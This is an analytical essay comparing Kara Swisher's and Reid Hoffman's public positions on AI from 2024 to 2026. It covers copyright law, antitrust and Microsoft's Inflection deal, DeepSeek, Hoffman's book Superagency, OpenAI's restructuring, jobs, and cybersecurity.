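The law is unsettled. The judge in the Times case had not ruled on fair use by early November 2026, although the US government had sided with OpenAI. A California judge has held that training Meta's AI on authors' books was fair use. But in September 2026, the first appeals court to address the question ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to build a rival search tool. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants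 Worried*, took the appeals ruling as a warning to companies like OpenAI. However, Ross's tool found existing court opinions and did not write text, so the ruling may not tell us much about chatbots.

Swisher's prediction about payment partly came true without a court ruling. On 29 May 2024, two weeks after the episode, Vox Media, which publishes her podcasts, announced a deal to license its work to OpenAI. Such deals are in tension with another argument she made on *Possible*, that people who create media now do better by staying fairly small. A large publisher has lawyers and an archive that an AI company might want to license, while a writer with one newsletter has little to bargain with and may get nothing unless the law requires payment.

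### Misinformation and how to shape capitalism

About eight minutes of the same episode covered misinformation and AI's effect on politics. Swisher can claim to be good at predicting such effects. She told Altman about her 2019 column, which predicted that if Trump lost the next election, he would claim on Twitter that his opponents had stolen it, right-wing media would spread the claim, and he would then ask his followers to act on it. Executives at Twitter and Facebook called her to complain about the column, but events after the 2020 election roughly matched her prediction.

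None of it required AI. Language models make forgeries much easier to produce, but the false claim that did the most damage in 2020 came from the president in his own name, and the networks carried it to his followers. A tool that spots forgeries would not have helped. This supports Swisher's habit of asking who controls the distribution of information, whereas Hoffman more often looks for a better tool.

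The last long topic was how to shape capitalism. Swisher told Altman that she did not begrudge companies their duty to shareholders, but that a few large firms in control of AI would have no similar duty to society. Altman had told her that cheap intelligence would give everyone the medical advice, legal advice and education that only rich people can buy now. Hoffman makes almost the same case for a tutor and a medical assistant on every phone. Swisher replied that it could happen, but that the rich could also keep the benefits. She and Hoffman disagree more about whether a handful of companies will let AI help poor people than about what it could do for them, which made antitrust a natural subject for their next meeting.

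### Hoffman's political money and the quarrel with Thiel

Swisher interviewed Hoffman in San Francisco at the Masters of Scale Summit, a conference he hosts. She released the recording on 28 October 2024, eight days before the presidential election. According to Vox Media's *Reid Hoffman on Trump, Elon, Peter Thiel and Lina Khan*, they discussed Musk, Thiel, Khan, AI, the election and how business leaders were responding to Trump.

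By then Hoffman was one of the most important donors to the Democratic Party. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in July, in *First Trump, now Harris*, that he had given $7 million that year to a leading political action committee (PAC), a group that raises and spends money on elections. He supported Kamala Harris after she replaced Biden as the candidate. He had also helped pay for a lawsuit by the writer E. Jean Carroll, who accused Trump of sexual assault.

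The Carroll lawsuit led to a public break between Hoffman and Thiel. At a conference in Sun Valley, Idaho, in July 2024, Thiel sarcastically thanked Hoffman for funding the lawsuit and making Trump a martyr. Hoffman reportedly answered that he wished he had made Trump an "actual martyr". Soon afterwards a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. Musk wrote on X that people like Hoffman had nearly got their dearest wish. Hoffman apologised, said that others had taken his words out of context, and condemned political violence. The context helps him, because he was repeating Thiel's own word, but the remark was still ugly. The podcast's description called Musk and Thiel his "former friends".

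### Lina Khan and the Inflection deal

Hoffman also drew criticism from the left that month. He told CNN that Lina Khan, the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was "a person who is not helping America" and that he hoped Harris would replace her. The FTC enforces American antitrust and consumer law, and Khan had taken a harder line on large companies than her recent predecessors. Senator Bernie Sanders called the remarks arrogant and said that billionaires should not tell candidates whom to keep. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Khan was doing an excellent job.

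Critics saw a conflict of interest because Hoffman was a director of Microsoft. Under Khan, the FTC had sued to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard, and had failed in court in 2023. A more recent Microsoft deal involved Hoffman more closely. In March 2024, the company hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff and licensed Inflection's technology.

Microsoft's deal with Inflection interested regulators because Microsoft hired the company's people and paid for a licence instead of buying it. A company that makes a large acquisition in the United States usually has to notify the government and wait for a review. One that hires people and pays for a licence may not have to, even if it ends up with nearly everything that made the other business valuable. In June 2024, the press reported that the FTC was looking into whether Microsoft had arranged the deal this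 way to avoid a review. When Hoffman called for Khan's replacement the next month, her agency was reportedly examining a deal between a company on whose board he sat and one he had helped to found.

British regulators reached a decision first. In September 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority found that the hiring amounted to a merger it could review, but cleared it because it saw no serious threat to competition. Khan's supporters could cite the decision to argue that such deals deserve a review, and Hoffman could cite it to argue that this one was harmless.

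Hoffman told CNN that he "certainly" had not pushed Harris to replace Khan. A person close to him told Quiroz-Gutierrez that his support for Harris "doesn't hinge on anything". These replies address the suspicion that he was trying to buy a policy with his donations, but not his conflict of interest, which would have been the same without them.

One reasonable argument for his position is that venture capitalists often get their money back when a large company buys a start-up, as Google did with YouTube in 2006, so they may fund fewer start-ups if regulators block too many purchases. But easy sales also let the largest companies absorb firms that might have competed with them. Inflection had set out to build an independent assistant, and within two years its best-known founder was running Microsoft's consumer AI. *Inside Silicon Valley's Most Important Conversations* (Purohit, 2024) describes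 Hoffman also interviewing him on stage at the same summit.

Hoffman supported some regulation, and had welcomed Biden's order on AI, which required companies to report safety tests. Wanting the government to check whether AI is safe is consistent with wanting it to leave mergers alone. But both positions suited Microsoft, which could easily report its tests and had much more to lose from an antitrust case. Support for a rule that would have hurt his own companies would be stronger evidence of his independence.

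Swisher wanted guardrails too, but she saw the companies' size as part of the danger. In March she told Altman that concentrating AI in a small group of people and companies was risky. Airhart (2024) reports in *Live with Kara Swisher* that she raised the concentration of power again at the University of Texas that October. Safety tests would not have satisfied her if the same few firms kept buying or hiring away their rivals.

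Harris lost the election, so nobody found out whether she would have kept Khan. Trump, whom Hoffman had spent millions trying to defeat, named a new FTC chairman on his first day back in office.

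## 2025 and 2026: Superagency, DeepSeek and how the two positions moved

The last known conversation between Swisher and Hoffman took place on *Pivot* about the end of January 2025, with Galloway as co-host. Hoffman's book *Superagency* had just come out, and a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had just alarmed stock market investors. *Masters of Scale* reran the episode for Hoffman's own listeners and listed its subjects as the hype and fears around DeepSeek, why spending money on AI is good, and the book. Hoffman covered the same subjects at length in other interviews that week, and the details of his arguments below come from those interviews.

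### DeepSeek and the spending on AI

DeepSeek's model did about as well as one of OpenAI's best, and DeepSeek said that training the underlying model cost less than $6 million. Investors wondered why American companies were spending billions. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

Hoffman thought the story was "radically incomplete". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?*, he said that DeepSeek's figure made sense only for the final training run. When people say that a model cost $100 million or $1 billion, they include all the attempts before that run. DeepSeek had written in its technical paper that its figure left out earlier research and experiments.

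He also believed DeepSeek had learned from a larger model. He told Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*, that to the best of his understanding it "required access to ChatGPT to train the way it did". If so, cheap models depend on someone first paying for an expensive one. A country would still have a good reason to keep spending, but the company that pays would have a weaker one, because its rivals can get much of the benefit for a fraction of the price.

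A week before the shares fell, Hoffman told NPR's Steve Inskeep that the world was "still underinvested" in AI, according to the transcript from The Public's Radio. Swisher was more doubtful by the end of the year. In Masters of Scale's *Kara Swisher takes on big tech* (2025), an interview for a show from Hoffman's podcast network, she said the money was going round in a circle, with the companies' spending improving the economy while the profits that should pay for it have yet to appear. She wouldn't call AI as a whole a bubble, because customers are buying it, but she used the word for Nvidia. It reminded her of Cisco, the network equipment maker whose shares collapsed after 2000, and she expected Nvidia's customers to start making their own chips.

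In January 2026, on Masters of Scale's *AI’s new tune, Davos & the need for CEO courage*, Hoffman defined a bubble more narrowly, as a frenzy that takes the economic system down with it when it breaks. By that definition, prices that are too high for a few months don't count. He had turned down some AI investments because of their price, and expected five to ten of any twenty he made to go wrong. Swisher's view was fairly close to his. She compared the spending to the gold rush, when people had to waste money "in order to create California".

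### The argument of *Superagency*

Hoffman wrote *Superagency* with Greg Beato, a technology writer. They argue that most fears about AI, whether about jobs, privacy or misinformation, are fears of losing agency, or control over one's own life. People had similar fears about the printing press and the car, and both eventually gave people more agency. "Superagency" is the extra gain when everyone else has the technology too. A car lets its owner travel further, and the owner also benefits when the doctor can drive to house calls.

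Hoffman accepts that new technology brings losses. For example, cars made it harder to ride a horse down the street. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that nearly a century of religious war followed the printing press, and he expects the transition to AI to be painful as well.

*Superagency* divides people into four groups by their view of AI. Doomers think AI threatens human existence and want to stop it. Gloomers think AI is inevitable and will go badly, with heavy job losses. Zoomers want as much AI as possible, as fast as possible. Hoffman calls himself a bloomer. Bloomers also want to move fast, but Knowledge at Wharton described them as driving forward "while tapping the brakes".

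The four groups are based on how hopeful people are about the technology and leave out Swisher's usual question of who controls it. She is enthusiastic about self-driving cars, gene editing and AI in medicine. In late 2025 she rejected both the idea that AI means doom and the idea that it will solve everything. Those views would make her a bloomer, except that she distrusts the companies that own the technology, and none of the groups is for people with that combination of views.

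Goldman suggested that humanity could decide how much pain to accept. Hoffman replied that he had never seen that happen. He said people have a right to build products and others have a right to adopt them, so "the market can choose", though cases such as cigarettes and opioids are harder.

### Cars, seat belts and the law

The car is also Hoffman's main example of how to govern AI through iterative deployment. Companies put cars on the road, people saw what went wrong, and rules followed. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the industry resisted seat belts and that society was right to insist on them.

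The history partly supports him. According to federal statistics, American road deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million miles driven in 1921 to about 5.5 in 1966, before Congress passed a national vehicle safety law. Better roads, better cars and state rules for drivers helped. But people were driving so much more that yearly deaths rose from about 13,000 to about 50,000. The 1966 law let the government set safety standards, and new cars had to have seat belts from 1968. The death rate has since fallen to about 1.3.

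Carmakers had known about seat belts for years before they had to install them. Experience on the road had shown the danger, but it took a law to make every company act. Seat belts are also a fairly clear case of a society deciding how much pain to accept, something Hoffman told Goldman he had never seen.

The comparison has other problems. The United States passed the 1966 law about half a century after the first mass-produced cars, while Hoffman expects AI to change society faster than anything before it. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, the way a carmaker can recall a faulty car. Unlike road deaths, which the police count, the harm an AI product does is often visible only to the company that makes it.

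To address that last problem, Hoffman proposed that a regulator name a harm, require audits to measure it and set fees that rise with the damage. His example was terrorist videos on social media. A company would pay little if one person saw a video, more if 10,000 did and still more if 100,000 did. The company could decide how to avoid the fees. This is much stronger than the regular reports he proposed to Swisher in 2017. But companies would choose their own auditors, and he said the results might go to the government without being published. The scheme is also better suited to harms that are easy to count.

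The investor Esther Dyson told Hoffman at the same event that the real problem seemed to be predatory business models, which AI lets companies expand enormously. Hoffman said rules should deal with particular uses, such as an AI that persuades people to smoke, and that he wouldn't slow down AI development in the meantime. Swisher makes the same objection as Dyson about social media. Hoffman's answer doesn't really address this objection, because a business model can be harmful even if no single use is bad enough to ban.

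### OpenAI's restructuring

In January 2025 OpenAI was trying to reduce its charity's control over its commercial arm. Hoffman told Goldman that this was the latest of several "micro pivots" the company had made because it needed more capital than philanthropists would give. The commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. As he understood the plan, the charity would get a large block of shares and the company would become more independent of it. He said that if the founders had known the future, they would have started OpenAI as a business. Two years earlier he had praised OpenAI for leaving all control with the charity.

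Goldman raised Meta's objection, sent to California's attorney general, that other companies could now start as charities, collect the benefits and then become businesses. Hoffman answered that the only structural advantage of a charity is lower tax, and OpenAI had no profits to tax. His answer overlooks trust. Musk and other donors gave money without getting shares, and people had reason to believe OpenAI's promises because no shareholder could profit from breaking them. Hoffman also has an interest in the matter because his foundation owns shares in OpenAI's commercial arm, although his spokesperson said any gains would go to philanthropy.

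OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025, announcing after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the charity would stay in control. It completed the restructuring that October. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the company and the right to appoint the company's directors, while Microsoft held about 27%. So the charity formally kept the power that Hoffman had expected it to give up. But nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the charity's directors would have had to overrule their own decisions to overrule the company. The foundation's wealth also now depends on the value of its shares. By June 2026, OpenAI had filed to sell shares to the public, as Pioneers of AI reported.

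When Swisher talked about OpenAI in late 2025, she focused more on whether it would last. In 2024 she had told Altman she hoped it would be the Google of this century, not the Netscape. Now she said it was "feeling a little Netscapey", because Google had the technology, data and businesses to overtake it.

### Technology leaders and Trump

Hoffman was mild about the executives who stood on stage at Trump's inauguration in January 2025. He told Inskeep that technology was the industry he would most want in dialogue with the president. When Inskeep mentioned critics who said Zuckerberg had bent the knee, Hoffman defended him as a business leader being responsive to his government, though he disagreed with Zuckerberg's decision to drop fact-checking on Facebook. That July he put some of the blame on his own party, and Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that Democrats "really did alienate a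 section of Silicon Valley" with their attacks on cryptocurrency and Big Tech.

A year after the inauguration, Hoffman wrote a newspaper column criticising the technology industry for its silence after federal immigration agents killed two American citizens in Minneapolis. Haider (2026), in *Reid Hoffman Urges Silicon Valley To Speak Out Against Trump's Policies*, quoted him using the critics' phrase himself: "We can't bend the knee". Briefly's *Reid Hoffman says business leaders are wrong to stay silent* reports that he also rejected the theory that executives can keep quiet until the trouble passes.

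Swisher had been harsher from the start of her late-2025 interview, describing the same executives as "grasping and grabbing for power". She called Trump "coin-operated" but didn't blame him for taking advantage, because the companies were "throwing money at him to get what they want". Zuckerberg's behaviour didn't surprise her because she thought he had never been nice. She also blamed journalists for idolising founders.

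Hoffman sees a lack of courage in how executives deal with Trump, while Swisher sees a business deal. If she is right, his appeals won't achieve much, because executives who are benefiting from the deal have no reason to stop. But he may be describing different people. In December 2026 he said that many who share his politics "duck their heads" because of intimidation, and those people are not the ones on stage with the president. His own position was also awkward, because Microsoft gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration while he was one of its directors.

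### Swisher on friction and public dislike

Swisher's main worry about AI in late 2025 was that chatbots are too agreeable. She feared that young people in "synthetic relationships" would never have to make an effort and would lose abilities as a result. She thinks people need friction to grow, while Silicon Valley treats it as a fault to remove. She had asked AI about a rash, but for her own work she had found few uses for it beyond headlines, a logo and better web search.

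By April 2026 Swisher was arguing more broadly on her podcast that AI was overhyped because "human beings don't like it". She compared it to a Twinkie, a factory-made American cake that may never taste like an apple. *'It tastes like a Twinkie'* (Fore, 2026) set her remarks beside a Walton Family Foundation survey of Generation Z, roughly people in their teens and twenties. Only 18% felt hopeful about using AI, down from 27% a year earlier, and nearly a third said it made them angry.

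Hoffman had expected the mood to get worse. Every's *Transcript* of his forecasts for 2026 includes a section on why the argument about AI might get uglier. In June he said that graduates who booed AI were making a mistake. He told them they could be "generation AI" and offer employers skills that older workers lack (Fortune, 2026). This advice is useful to an individual graduate, but it doesn't help much if employers are hiring fewer graduates overall.

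The survey shows that Swisher is right that people dislike AI. It is weaker evidence that AI is overhyped, because people often use things they dislike, and at work the employer usually decides. She had made the point about employers herself a few months earlier, when she said that companies will cut jobs whenever it saves money and that a law firm wouldn't keep people to do what AI can do.

### AI agents and the future of work

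Some companies have since acted as she predicted. Fore reported that the payments firm Block cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000 early in 2026, and its head, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools and smaller teams allowed a new way of working. This counts against Hoffman's 2023 argument that more productive companies would keep most of their people. He could reply that some employers use AI as an excuse, as he suspected of IBM. Amazon's case is less clear. Jassy had predicted that AI would shrink its office workforce, but when the company cut 14,000 jobs a few months later, he said AI wasn't really the reason.

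Swisher's suggestion in April that AI was close to a technical ceiling has held up less well. By June, Anthropic had released AI agents that carry out legal tasks on their own. The host of Pioneers of AI said the agents did essentially what successful legal start-ups had been selling, and that she might no longer invest in such a start-up.

The legal agents support Hoffman's forecast that agents would spread beyond coding in 2026. But agents fit poorly with his picture of AI as a co-pilot, because the more of a task they can finish alone, the less they need a person in charge. He seems to have started preparing for this. In June 2026 he told Pioneers of AI that even if AI became more effective at everything, people would still need roles and would create markets that provided them. In 2023 he had said that people would keep their place because they made the work better, but he now allowed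 that they might keep it because society wants them to, which is a political choice.

### Hoffman's dual mandate

Hoffman discussed AI with Galloway again in May 2026, this time without Swisher. Prof G Media advertised the episode, *The Case for AI Optimism*, as the "bull case for AI amid rising public skepticism". Its subjects included jobs, inequality and Hoffman's framework for regulation.

In September, Hoffman (2026) set out a fuller position in *AI for All Americans*, arguing that the country has a "dual mandate" to bring prosperity to the many and to secure American leadership in AI, while keeping people safe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called for slower development of the most powerful models and for independent evaluators inside the labs, and Altman had agreed with much of it. Hoffman applauded them but thought they had overlooked how ordinary people will benefit.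 If companies and governments can negotiate over safety, he wrote, they can also negotiate over those benefits.

This is a real change from January 2025, when he said that broad access to AI would "very naturally happen", because Bill Gates and an Uber driver have the same smartphone. In the essay he wrote that too many Americans were still waiting for the prosperity that technology was supposed to bring them. He had also become more worried about catastrophe. In 2025 he called talk of superintelligence "science fiction conversations", but in the essay he accepted that there is "genuine existential risk".

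Hoffman changed his mind fastest about data centres. In January 2026 he said critics had not yet shown that data centres raise electricity bills. By September he was mocking people who denied it, and wrote that data centres had pushed up costs by 20% in places like New Jersey. He still opposed a general ban, but thought each community should decide whether to accept a data centre and on what terms. According to *Сооснователь LinkedIn призвал власти сосредоточиться на пользе ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, he suggested in a Washington Post interview legally binding promises of lower electricity bills, jobs and protection from noise, along with free AI assistants for help with health, education and law.

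These terms would raise costs for companies Hoffman has invested in, which makes the proposal more credible than his earlier support for safety reports. He is more protective of ownership. When he was asked on Pioneers of AI in June about a public fund holding part of the AI companies, he liked the idea of a fund but compared taking a percentage of the companies to stealing property. Swisher worries about who owns and controls AI, which a better deal on electricity wouldn't change.

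### The "cyber hurricane"

On 7 December 2026 Hoffman predicted that the next year would be a "cyber hurricane", and said it had already started. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year*, reported that Hoffman was then asked whether AI's skill at mathematics meant engineers would have to replace the encryption that protects the internet. He answered that "it's above 0% that we need to rewrite the internet", but gave no probability for the hurricane itself.

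Hoffman's example was a series of attacks in October that heated supermarket refrigerators across France. He said he had no inside information but thought Iran was behind them and that the attackers had probably used openly released AI models with the safety limits removed. France has blamed a unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denies it, according to Lichtenberg. If Hoffman is right, the attacks support his 2023 warning about releasing capable models openly. But he was guessing about the AI, so the attacks are better evidence that hackers can damage ordinary equipment than that AI helped them do it.

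Hoffman wants to counter the danger by putting more AI and computing power into defence. He still opposes slowing down, even though he had praised Amodei's proposals in September. "It's not by slowing down we get better predictive abilities," he said. That may be true, but people who want to slow down mostly want time to repair things. Hoffman himself gave them a good argument when he said that the encryption built into chips would take longest to fix. Owners have to replace those chips one machine at a time, and releasing the most capable models later would give them more time to do it.
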